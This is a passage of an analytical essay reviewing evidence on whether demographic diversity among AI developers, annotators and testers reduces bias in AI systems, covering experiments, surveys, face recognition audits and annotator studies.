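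The researchers could randomise data, reminders and rewards, but not gender or ethnicity. For instance, women who join a machine-learning bootcamp may differ from the men there in earlier training, which could hide a real gender difference or create a false one.

The task also left out the choices on which builders seem most likely to differ, because Cowgill and colleagues had already decided what to predict, which data to use and how to measure success. They graded every program on a representative population, so correcting the bias in the sample would improve an engineer's mark. Most firms instead test a model on records from the same source as the training data, where correcting a bias can make the model look less accurate. The experiment therefore could not show whether engineers who care about fairness behave differently from their colleagues when correcting a bias would hurt their results.

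### Errors that men shared

The engineers' prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender, and two men were more likely to make similar errors. Cowgill and colleagues simulated teams by averaging the predictions of two engineers. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions gave a more accurate result than averaging two men's, because the man's and woman's predictions were equally good and their errors were unrelated, while averaging two men's predictions compounded their shared errors.

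This shows that builders' errors can depend on their gender, which supports the averaging argument for mixed teams. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the builders share, even if it improves accuracy. Cowgill and colleagues found no difference in bias between men's and women's programs, so their results give no reason to expect averaging across gender to make the predictions fairer to women.

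It is also unclear why the men's errors were alike. They may have thought about the problem in similar ways, taken the same earlier courses, or discussed the homework with the same friends. The researchers adapted their design to limit cheating and the spread of information between groups, which makes copying a less likely explanation. The trial's public registration lists a comparison of men with other engineers but not correlated errors, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a hiring policy on it.

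The engineers in these simulated teams never spoke to each other. Real colleagues can point out a fault, argue about it or ignore the person who raised it, and averaging two finished programs doesn't capture any of these interactions.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, misread the result in December 2020. The original web address of its article contains the words "white men are the worst at reducing AI bias". The site later changed the headline and text to correct a "misinterpretation of the paper's findings", according to an editor's note. The corrected article says that individual engineers were about equally biased regardless of race or gender, but that men were more likely to make the same errors as each other.

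The mistake was to treat similar errors as worse errors. Suppose two men misjudge the same ten candidates, while two other engineers misjudge ten each with no overlap. All four are equally accurate, and the only difference is that the two men are less able to catch each other's errors. The headline also singled out white men, who made up only about a fifth of the sample if white engineers were as likely as the others to be men.

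We Count's *Study Finds Diversity in Data Science Teams Is Key*, an entry on a website that lists articles about bias, appears to preserve the replacement headline, which called team diversity "key in reducing algorithmic bias". This headline is less critical of white men but still overstates the finding, because the experiment involved no working teams and the main cause of bias was the data.

### Reminders and technical guidance

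The simple reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Variance is the scatter in a program's predictions, and bias is their tendency to err in one direction. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. If a program underrates women by 5 points and its random errors have a standard deviation of 10, the average squared error is 25 + 100 = 125. If a reminder leads the engineer to work more carefully and the standard deviation falls to 8, the average squared error drops to 25 + 64 = 89, but the program still underrates women by 5 points.

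An employer who sent such a reminder and checked only overall accuracy would conclude that it had worked. To find out whether it had helped women, the employer would have to check the direction of the errors for each group.

Technical guidance had mixed results. Engineers who understood the paper on correcting a biased sample reduced bias. But most engineers did not follow its advice, and the guidance group as a whole produced worse programs than the group that received only the reminder. When they registered the trial, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua noted that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

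The success of those who understood the guidance is weaker evidence than the comparison between whole groups, because understanding was not randomly assigned. Better engineers were probably more likely to understand the paper, and they might have produced less biased programs without it. Still, knowing how to correct a sample was associated with lower bias in this experiment, while gender, minority status and implicit attitudes were not. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a firm with skewed data has more reason to seek informational diversity, for example by adding a colleague trained in survey statistics, than demographic diversity for its own sake.

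### Student pairs and a loan system

Cowgill and colleagues gave their engineers a predefined problem. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, studied an earlier stage, when a team decides which features a system should have. They asked 54 software engineering and computer science students to work in pairs on a fictional bank's plan for an AI system to assess credit risk and approve loans.

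Each pair spent about an hour discussing 24 possible features and rated each one from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Eight promoted equal treatment, for example by considering other evidence for customers with little credit history. Another eight risked unfairness, for example by flagging applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The remaining eight were unrelated to fairness. The students did not know these categories, which three reviewers had agreed on beforehand.

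The researchers paired the students at random and collected their demographic details only after the task. They then compared 13 "LGBTQ-diverse" pairs, in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, with 14 "non-diverse" pairs, in which both identified as heterosexual. The table gives all their numerical results, as averages per pair.

| Measure | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Non-diverse pairs |
|---|---|---|
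| Fair features given top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rejected (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Pro-fairness score: the two rows above added together (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Misprioritisation score: fair features rejected plus risky features given top priority (out of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| Fair features given a middle rating of 2 or 3 (out of 8) | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Risky features given a middle rating of 2 or 3 (out of 8) | 1.31 | 2.29 |

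The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected nearly one more risky feature each than the non-diverse pairs, which is the best evidence in the study for an effect of diversity. But the non-diverse pairs were more willing to give top priority to features that promote fairness. Overall, the LGBTQ-diverse pairs' combined score was higher by 0.42 of a feature out of 16. That lead would have disappeared if the 13 pairs had made six fewer pro-fairness choices out of their total of 208, a difference that one or two unusual pairs could account for.

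The difference in the misprioritisation score is even less reliable, because the table is slightly inconsistent. Every feature received a top, middle or bottom rating, so we can calculate how many mistakes of this kind each group made from the other rows. They imply 2.23 per pair for the LGBTQ-diverse group and 2.21 for the non-diverse group, which reverses the reported order. The difference is so small that a discrepancy of one rating in each group is enough to reverse it.

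The same arithmetic shows that both kinds of pair gave top priority to about 1.4 or 1.5 of the eight risky features, a result that Magalhães and colleagues do not discuss. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs were more likely to reject a risky feature outright where others gave it a middle rating, but they were no less likely to give one top priority. In a real project, a team would build the top-priority features first.

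Magalhães and colleagues ran no statistical tests, because they judged the sample too small, and they say they don't claim that the results generalise statistically. With 13 pairs in one group and 14 in the other, a test would reliably detect only a gap of more than one standard deviation. Yet their title says that diversity "promotes" fairness, and they write that their findings show the value of inclusive teams. They also interpret middle ratings differently in the two groups, describing them as careful consideration when LGBTQ-diverse pairs gave them to fair features and as hesitation when non-diverse pairs gave them to risky features.

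The researchers also did not decide in advance which kind of diversity to study. The questionnaire covered gender, race, sexual orientation, disability, neurodivergence and socioeconomic background, and they chose sexual orientation afterwards because it split the pairs into two groups of similar size. That is more defensible than choosing the trait with the most striking result. They also had an ethical reason for waiting, since asking students to disclose their sexual orientation before forming pairs could have exposed them. But the other traits were spread unevenly between the groups. If the LGBTQ-diverse pairs included more women or more students from poor families, for example, those traits might explain the difference in ratings.

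The definition of a diverse pair is also a problem, because two gay students would count as a diverse pair even though they share a sexual orientation. The study therefore measures something closer to normic diversity than to variety within a pair. It can't separate the effect of mixing people from the effect of having an LGBTQIA+ student in the pair.

The students' written comments hint at how mixed pairs might work differently. LGBTQ-diverse pairs more often described debating and negotiating, and one said it had been important to agree on criteria for breaking ties. Non-diverse pairs more often said the discussion had been smooth or they had agreed from the start. This fits the theory that people who differ from one another check their reasoning more thoroughly. But the students wrote these comments afterwards, and four non-diverse pairs chose not to comment. A pair in each group also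 mentioned increasing the bank's profit, so the groups' motives overlapped.

### Who notices bias in a finished system

Other researchers have tested whether people can spot bias in systems they didn't build. Most participants were members of the public, so the results are only indirect evidence about model builders.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, none of them technical experts. The participants used a dashboard to examine software that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers had created 10,000 artificial candidates and planted biases related to age, gender and language fluency, so they knew which groups the software treated worst. Each participant chose a trait and tried to name the worst-treated group.

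Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Participants who spent longer on the task did better. Scores on a test of understanding of the fairness measures did not predict success, probably because the dashboard displayed the worst-scoring groups so plainly that people could find the answer without understanding the measures.

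Verheyden and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, or between HR staff and job seekers. Their published statistics imply the same split in both comparisons, with 23 of 35 people succeeding in one group and 19 of 35 in the other. The gap is 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23 points. The study can't rule out a substantial difference in either direction, so it does not show that gender or role is irrelevant.

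Successful participants did tend to be younger. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful participant, the successful one would be younger about two times out of three. But this was one comparison among many in a small sample. Participants also used an unfamiliar dashboard in a single session, and younger people may simply have learned to use it faster.

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar, provides the clearest sign that a person's background can affect whether they notice bias. In three online experiments, 769 lay participants saw a prototype that classified facial expressions, along with examples of its training data. In some versions, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black. A system trained on such images could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion.

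Most participants did not notice a problem. *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Penn State's account of the research, says that people generally began to suspect bias only when they saw the system make more mistakes on Black faces. In the last experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to see bias in the training data, though often only when the unhappy faces were all Black.

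This gives limited support to the argument from lived experience. Black participants were quicker to suspect a dataset that portrayed their own group badly, but they did not have this advantage with every kind of unbalanced data. The researchers also asked participants whether the system seemed to treat racial groups equally, and answering that is easier than finding an unknown fault in a large dataset. A team that relied on its members to look over the training images could still miss a great deal. Measuring the system's errors for each group would give everyone on the team the kind of evidence that most participants responded to.

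Noticing unfairness does not always lead people to correct it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The workers received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. The model used the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's university for others, with attendance at a women's college serving as a proxy for gender. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact about the applicant had influenced the prediction.

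These charts helped people recognise the bias when the model used gender directly, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts agreed more often with the model's biased predictions, so their own decisions became less fair. When the model used the university, telling participants about its bias and about the link between certain universities and gender helped them recognise the unfairness more often and make more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged applicants. The experiment did not test whether it mattered who the reviewers were, but it suggests that telling existing staff about a known proxy can help them even if they would not have discovered it themselves.

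In a small experiment, prompts also helped the people building a model. *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* reports that 34 participants had ten minutes to build a mortgage model with a simplified tool. Some saw a notice whenever they selected a sensitive fact such as race, gender or ethnicity, and later saw charts explaining their model. The others saw only performance scores. Participants who received the notices and charts used fewer sensitive facts, and their models had substantially smaller gaps between groups in the share of qualified applicants approved.

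Cowgill and colleagues' general reminder did little to reduce bias. The mortgage tool may have worked better because its notice appeared at the moment of a risky choice and named the relevant fact. However, the two experiments used different tasks and measures, and the mortgage experiment combined notices with charts, so we cannot tell whether the notices or the charts made the difference.

### What a direct test would need

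None of these experiments compared models built by mixed teams with models built by uniform teams. Researchers could do this by assigning people to teams at random, even though they can't assign gender or ethnicity. For gender, a good test would compare all-male, all-female and mixed teams. Without the all-female teams, researchers couldn't tell whether mixed teams did better because they were mixed or simply because they included women.

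The teams would also need to choose the target variable and the data themselves, since the theory predicts that diversity helps most with open-ended decisions. The researchers would hold back accurate outcomes, as Cowgill and colleagues did with the maths scores, and use them to measure each model's errors for every group. Recording the teams' discussions would show whether a team missed a fault or noticed it and did nothing.

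Such an experiment would be expensive because each team produces only one model, so 400 engineers in teams of four would produce only 100. With 50 mixed and 50 all-male teams, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting a gap of 0.3 would take about 350 teams, or 1,400 engineers, and adding all-female teams would require another 700 engineers.

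## Comparisons of teams, companies and deployed systems

Working teams already differ in their make-up, so researchers can compare them without recruiting 1,400 engineers for an experiment. But people aren't assigned to these teams at random, because companies choose whom to hire and people choose where to work. The circumstances that produce a mixed team may also produce a fairer system.

Suppose that 20% of the systems built at rich firms, which can afford regular fairness checks, have a serious fairness failure, against 40% at poorer firms, and that a team's make-up has no effect. If 80% of mixed teams and 40% of uniform teams work at rich firms, then 24% of the mixed teams' systems will have a failure, against 32% of the uniform teams' systems. The mixed teams look better by 8 percentage points only because more of them work at rich firms. Statisticians call this confounding. Researchers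 can reduce it by comparing teams at rich firms only with teams at other rich firms, but they can only adjust for circumstances they have recorded.

A company's record on bias can also affect how diverse its teams are. A company may respond to a public scandal over a biased product by hiring more women and members of minorities. A survey the next year would then find diverse teams at the companies with the worst records.

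### What AI professionals report about their own teams

Park (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias, Marketplaces, and Diversity Regulation*, surveyed AI professionals in Silicon Valley about diversity and bias in the AI the industry supplies. Value diversity (variety in beliefs and goals) was associated with less bias. Demographic diversity alone made no significant difference to the amount of bias or to the effort people put into removing it.

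If this is right, a company can't expect fairer products just from hiring people of different genders and ethnicities. The result supports building a team whose members disagree, including some who may think fairness matters less than accuracy or profit, rather than a team of idealists who would all share the same values.

The evidence for it is weak, though, because the respondents reported the bias themselves, and people can only report faults they know about. For example, two teams might each build a system with ten faults. The first team notices six and fixes four, so six remain, and it knows about two of them. The second team notices two and fixes neither, so all ten remain, and it also knows about two. Both teams would report the same amount of bias in a survey. If the first team had fixed only two faults, it would report more bias than the second, even though its system would still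 be fairer.

Another problem is that the same people described both their teams and their products. People who are happier at work may be more likely to say both that their colleagues bring a healthy range of views and that their products are fair, which alone could produce a link between value diversity and low bias. People also learn about their colleagues' values mainly when a team argues openly. A manager who encourages argument could therefore make a team seem more varied in its values and also make its products fairer, even if its members' values were no more varied than those of other teams.

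Park (2025) surveyed people at a single point in time, so the results can't show whether a change in a team came before a change in its products. The survey found no significant demographic effect, but one may still exist. Park presented the findings at a conference and called them preliminary. They are a reason for future studies to measure value diversity and demographic diversity separately, ideally with somebody outside the team also testing the products.

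### Code written by mixed teams

Anyone can inspect public code, so studies of it don't have to rely on self-reports. In *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Gender Diversity on Code Quality*, Cynthia and Roy (2025) examined code that accompanied AI research papers and was posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit projects. They used software to infer each contributor's gender from name and location, and found seven errors when they checked 500 of its guesses by hand. They compared 39 projects that had both male and female contributors with 156 that had contributors of only one gender. Every project had two to six contributors.

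The mixed projects were more popular, with a median of 42 forks (copies that other programmers make to work on) against 22 for the single-gender projects. They were also larger, with a median of 26 code files against 16. Ten of the 16 numerical features differed significantly between the two groups and by more than a negligible amount.

Most of these differences were small. Cynthia and Roy measured them with Cliff's δ, which compares every mixed project with every single-gender one:

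δ = P(mixed scores higher) − P(mixed scores lower)

A δ between 0.147 and 0.33 counted as small. If there are no ties, the mixed project scores higher in 57% to 67% of such pairs. The effect size was medium for the number of open issues, which are unresolved problem reports and requests.

Team size could explain much of this. Women made up about 10% of the contributors in the 228 projects from which Cynthia and Roy drew their sample. If men and women joined projects at random, about 18% of two-person teams would be mixed, compared with 47% of six-person teams. Mixed projects would therefore have more contributors on average, and more contributors can write more code and attract more users. Limiting both groups to teams of two to six people reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

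A project's popularity could also make its contributors more diverse. On GitHub, a contributor may be a stranger who found a mistake and sent in a correction. A project with thousands of users will attract more such strangers, so it is more likely to have at least one woman among its contributors. Cynthia and Roy acknowledge that experience, project scope and outside contributions may have influenced their results.

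Cynthia and Roy checked code quality with SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems. Mixed projects generally had simpler code and fewer "code smells", patterns that suggest poor design, but they also had more security warnings. Cynthia and Roy did not run a significance test on these differences, because sorting the projects by size left only five medium and eight large mixed projects. They call the findings exploratory.

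The study counted all-female teams as "non-diverse" and grouped them with all-male teams. This fits the egalitarian concept of diversity, but it is odd in a study concerned with what women contribute. Women made up a small share of contributors, so there were probably very few all-female teams, and the rule can't have changed the averages much. But without a separate all-female group, the results can't show whether the mix of genders mattered or just the presence of a woman.

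Cynthia and Roy also compared code by men and women within the mixed projects, and concluded that the women's was of consistently higher quality. But when their figures are roughly adjusted for the amount of code, women did better in the small projects and slightly worse in the large ones. In the large projects, files written only by women had 633 code smells and files written only by men had 2,053, but the men had written much more code. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a program and tends to rise with the amount of code, was 2,401 for the women's files and 9,221 for the men's. This gives about 26 smells per 100 points of complexity for women and 22 for men. In the small projects, the same calculation gives 12 for women and 29 for men.

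Above all, Cynthia and Roy did not measure fairness. They suggest that poor code can spread bias, but a tidy and popular program can be just as biased as a messy one. SonarQube will not detect the bias in a hiring model built on prejudiced managers' ratings.

### Diversity and performance in teams of every kind

Researchers have studied the performance of teams far more often than the fairness of what they build. The largest synthesis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), combined 2,638 results from 615 reports after a search in 13 languages. It was a registered report, so the researchers committed to a plan of analysis before they had the results, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives the answer they want.

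Each result is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when diversity and performance are unrelated. The last column of the table converts the correlation into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better, assuming diversity and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | 95% confidence interval | More diverse team does better |
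|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic (such as gender, age, ethnicity) | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive (such as education, personality, values) | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | 50.6% |
| Job-related (such as role, time in the organisation) | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | 51.3% |

Before starting, Wallrich and colleagues decided to treat any correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter. All three averages are positive but well below 0.1. A study would need about 4,450 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.042. With 195 projects, Cynthia and Roy could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.2 or larger.

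Results vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations for demographic diversity lie between −0.18 and 0.21. The more diverse team would do better 44% of the time at the low end of that range and 57% of the time at the high end. Diversity may therefore help or harm in a particular setting, and it is hard to say which.

They tested many possible explanations and found only modest ones. Job-related and cognitive diversity had a more positive link with performance when the work was complex. Diversity overall had a correlation of 0.058 with performance in research and development teams, compared with 0.020 in other teams. These findings fit the theory that varied knowledge helps most with open-ended problems, and building an AI system is usually complex work. But complexity did not significantly change the link between demographic diversity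 and performance, and demographic diversity is the kind most advocates have in mind.

In research on teams in general, variety in gender, nationality, degree subject, job role and tenure had small positive correlations with performance. Variety in age, ethnicity, level of education and values had no statistically significant correlation, so this research has no counterpart to Park's finding about values. Both results could be true, since an argument about values may slow a team down and still improve what it builds.

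Wallrich and colleagues suspect that the result for gender is also confounded, and reflects recruitment rather than variety. An employer who is willing to hire women when competitors are not can choose from more good candidates. Its mixed team would do better because the members are more capable, and a competitor that hired women only to balance its numbers would not see the same benefit.

Published results also appear too favourable to diversity. Significant negative correlations between demographic diversity and performance appeared only about a third as often as a statistical model of publication predicted, although the margin of error was wide. The true average may therefore be lower than 0.014. Researchers who set out to test an effect of diversity also reported stronger links than those who merely recorded it along the way. The studies by Park and by Cynthia and Roy were both designed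 to test such an effect, so their results are probably skewed in the same direction.

Wallrich and colleagues could not test whether a supportive climate or psychological safety makes diversity more useful, because too few studies had recorded them. Psychological safety is people's confidence that they can speak up without being punished. Both conditions matter most for the steps between noticing a fault and getting it fixed. The small average effects therefore don't rule out a larger benefit in teams where people listen to one another.

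Performance may also be a poor proxy for fairness. The studies in the meta-analysis measured outcomes such as productivity, creativity and profit, and 43% of the results came from top management teams. A team that postpones a launch for a month to repair a biased model may score worse on all of these measures. The meta-analysis provides good reason not to promise companies that diversity will make their teams much more effective, but little evidence on whether diversity reduces the number of people an AI system treats badly.

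### Face recognition from East Asia and the West

Researchers have measured the fairness of face recognition products from many developers. A face recognition algorithm compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

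*An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) used results from a 2006 competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research groups in China, Japan and Korea entered five algorithms, and groups in France, Germany and the United States entered eight. The study put each algorithm's scores on a common scale and added them up for each region to make one combined East Asian algorithm and one combined Western algorithm.

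They first tested the East Asian and Western algorithms on about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of white faces. With the threshold set high enough to keep false positives rare, as security systems require, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces and the Western one on white faces. Psychologists have long known that people also recognise faces of their own race better than others, and call this the other-race effect.

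Combining eight Western algorithms did not remove the gap between the races, most likely because the eight shared a bias.

A smaller test gave a less symmetrical result. It used 80 pairs of faces, matched for sex and limited to young adults, and measured accuracy across all possible thresholds. Both algorithms did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, but the gap was much larger for the Western algorithm. The researchers also showed these pairs to 26 students at a Texas university. White students did substantially better on white faces, while East Asian students did slightly better on East Asian ones.

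A much larger evaluation, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), found a similar pattern in newer software. It ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False-negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

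Some algorithms developed in China instead had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. When NIST announced the findings, it said that some algorithms from Asian countries had no dramatic gap in false positives between Asian and white faces, whereas algorithms developed in the United States had high false-positive rates for Asians, African Americans and Native Americans.

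A company's location affects both its staff and its data, so this result doesn't prove that engineers build better systems for people like themselves. A company in Shanghai probably employs mostly Chinese engineers, and can also collect photos of Chinese faces more easily than a company in Berlin. Either the engineers or the data could produce the result. So could the company's customers, who would soon complain about a product that confused one Chinese person with another.

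Neither group of researchers could separate these causes. The developers in the 2006 competition had submitted finished programs, so Phillips and colleagues could not see the code or the training images. They suspected that the images were the cause. All the research groups had taken part in an earlier contest and had probably trained on its photographs, of which 70% were of white people and 22% of East Asian people. If the East Asian groups had also used local photographs, their algorithms would have learned from both populations, which would explain why the East Asian algorithm had the smaller gap in the matched test.

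Grother and colleagues also treated a developer's location as a stand-in for the faces in its training data, and did not try to analyse cause and effect. In the experiment on maths scores by Cowgill and colleagues, poor data caused most of the bias, which makes it more plausible that training data explains the gap but does not prove it for faces. A direct test would have engineers in both countries train algorithms on the same two sets of images, one mostly white and one mostly East Asian. Comparing the results by image set and by country would show whether the data or the engineers' choices caused the gap.

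Engineers could affect a face recognition algorithm in ways that a list of its training images wouldn't reveal. Someone reviewing the algorithm's mistakes may see at once that two faces of their own race belong to different people, but take longer with faces of another race. That would lead a team to fix some errors before others, depending on who is on it, but nobody has measured this effect.

Even if the engineers' backgrounds fully explained these results, they would not show that diversity helps. The Chinese algorithms that did well on East Asian faces may have come from teams made up entirely of Chinese engineers. The results would instead suggest that a team should resemble the people its system will serve. A company that sells to airports around the world would then need a very mixed team, but a uniform team could be enough for a company that sells to one country.

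### How large the gaps are now

Face recognition has improved greatly since 2019, but large gaps remain in some products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches that compare one photograph with a database of about 350,000 people. A false positive occurs when the algorithm matches someone who isn't in the database to someone who is. In a shop or sports ground, this error can get an innocent person thrown out or detained.

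In one of NIST's examples, the false-positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women is 19 times as high, and in a third, the rate is no more than three times as high. A buyer could therefore get a large or small gap depending on the product.

These ratios partly reflect who is in the database, which contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women. Most false matches are between people who look alike, so an East Asian woman has more chances of being mistaken for someone else. A rough correction divides each ratio by the size of the group relative to East European women. The factor of 200 for East Asian women then falls to about 60, because there are 3.4 times as many of them. The factor of 19 for West African women rises to about 50, because there are only 0.38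 times as many. After this correction, the two gaps are nearly equal.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises its tests of one-to-one comparison, lists too few images of a group in the training data as one possible cause of such gaps, which can appear even when the photographs are excellent. False negatives come mainly from poor photography, which better training images would not fix. Examples include lighting that is too dim for dark skin and a camera that nobody has adjusted for a very tall person.

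Some developers had found ways to close the gap years earlier. In the 2019 evaluation, Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for several search algorithms, including one from Idemia, which had publicly described its method. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a May 2026 trade-press article in Biometric Update, reports that gaps between groups are also shrinking in the newest software that estimates age from photographs.

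NIST's results give error rates by group for each developer's algorithm. If the developers disclosed who had built each algorithm and what images they had used, researchers could compare mixed and uniform teams with similar data, which would be a much better study of teams than any done so far. The sample would still be small, with 99 developers. The correlation between a team's diversity and the size of its error gap would have to be about 0.28 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is several times larger than the average correlations between diversity and performance.

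### Who found the known failures

Another way to look for an effect of diversity is to look at who discovered well-known failures. The best-known case is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by two Black women, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research. Buolamwini had earlier found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Gebru tested three commercial products that classify a person's gender from a photograph, including one from Microsoft. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women but at most 0.8% of light-skinned men.

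Grother and colleagues think it is a mistake to cite this result as evidence about face recognition, as people often do. Guessing someone's gender and deciding whether two photographs show the same person are different tasks that use different software. Concern about the gender-classification products still helped prompt NIST's large evaluation of face recognition in 2019.

Buolamwini's experience with the mask is a very direct example of lived experience leading to a discovery. We cannot infer from it how much more often people from affected groups find such failures, because famous cases leave out everyone who looked and found nothing. Suppose that 100 people test face software, 40 of them women of colour, and that each has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault. On average, women of colour would make four of the ten discoveries. That is far more than their share of the profession, but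 the reason would be that a larger proportion of them chose to look, not that they were better at finding faults.

The choice to look is still valuable in itself, though, to a company that wants to find its faults. A woman who tests a product on dark-skinned women because she is one has run a test that the product's developers apparently did not. The case therefore supports the argument from lived experience, although some of the benefit that advocates usually credit to insight came from motivation. But it also shows that a company can learn about a fault from outsiders, since neither woman worked for the other two companies.

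In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up that tested new versions of the same three products and added two from other companies. The three original companies had cut their error rates for dark-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, one of the two additions, misclassified 31% of dark-skinned women.

This looks like strong, though not conclusive, evidence that public testing makes companies fix their products. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon, which might have started further behind and improved by just as much. The improvements took less time than a company would normally need to change the make-up of its workforce, so it is more likely that existing staff fixed the products after somebody measured the problem and named the companies.

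Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (May 2026) describes a more recent audit of hiring software, covering 4 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 150 employers. A single company had built the software, which either recommended or did not recommend each applicant. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, which flags a job if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. They found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the software failed this test for their group. If recommendation rates had been equal, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

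When the researchers pooled all the jobs, however, the problem no longer showed up. Suppose, for example, that 500 Black and 500 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. For the warehouse jobs, the software recommends 60% of the Black applicants and 40% of the white ones. For the finance jobs, it recommends 30% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white ones. Overall, it recommends 45% of each group. Yet a Black applicant for a finance job is only three fifths as likely to be recommended as a white one, and the software fails the test for white applicants to warehouse jobs.

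Any team that checked only the pooled figure, whatever its make-up, would have concluded that the software was fair. A Black engineer at the software company might have suspected a problem sooner, but would still have needed to break down the results by job to find it. Even an employer with a very diverse staff was in a worse position to find the problem, because it had not built the model and could see only its own applicants.

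The audit also provides little evidence about what kind of team builds fair software, because all 150 employers used the same supplier, so the sample includes only one group of builders. If the employers with more diverse staff had fairer outcomes, the difference would have to come from the jobs they advertised, the people who applied or the way they used the recommendations.

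## Who labels the data and who tests the model

Among the people who build models, researchers have studied the backgrounds of annotators and testers most directly. Annotators label data or rate a model's outputs. Hundreds of annotators can rate the same output, so researchers can compare them far more easily than teams that each build one system.

Suppose a company wants a filter that removes toxic comments from a website. It pays annotators to label a few thousand comments as toxic or harmless, and those labels become the training target, as managers' ratings did in the hiring example. If the annotators mistake a dialect for rudeness, the filter will remove harmless comments in that dialect.

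If the company also runs a chatbot, it may pay annotators to rate the replies and use the share they call unsafe as its measure of safety. A harm that the annotators don't recognise won't change that figure. The company may also hire red-teamers, who deliberately try to make the chatbot produce harmful replies. Engineers then work through the faults the red-teamers found, so a fault that nobody looked for is likely to still be there at release.

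### Which groups see which harms

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of these five at 3.85 out of 5, and white participants rated it at 3.59. The gap is 0.3 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time. The gap between women and men was about the same size.

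Participants' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their gender or race did. Participants also filled in a questionnaire on racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, and those with higher scores found the five posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Squaring the correlation shows that these beliefs were associated with about 26% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 2.5% for gender and 1% for race. The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of participants were Black. A questionnaire about racism would be expected to predict how people react to racist posts. Still, a company could balance its annotators by race and gender and get very different labels depending on what they believed.

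Stricter annotators aren't always fairer. Sap and colleagues found that conservative participants were more likely to rate posts in African American English as offensive, and a filter trained on their labels would remove more harmless posts by Black users.

The main early resource for chatbots was the set of ratings published in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had 123 Americans rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and kept the ratings from 104 raters after removing careless work. Another 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 other conversations.

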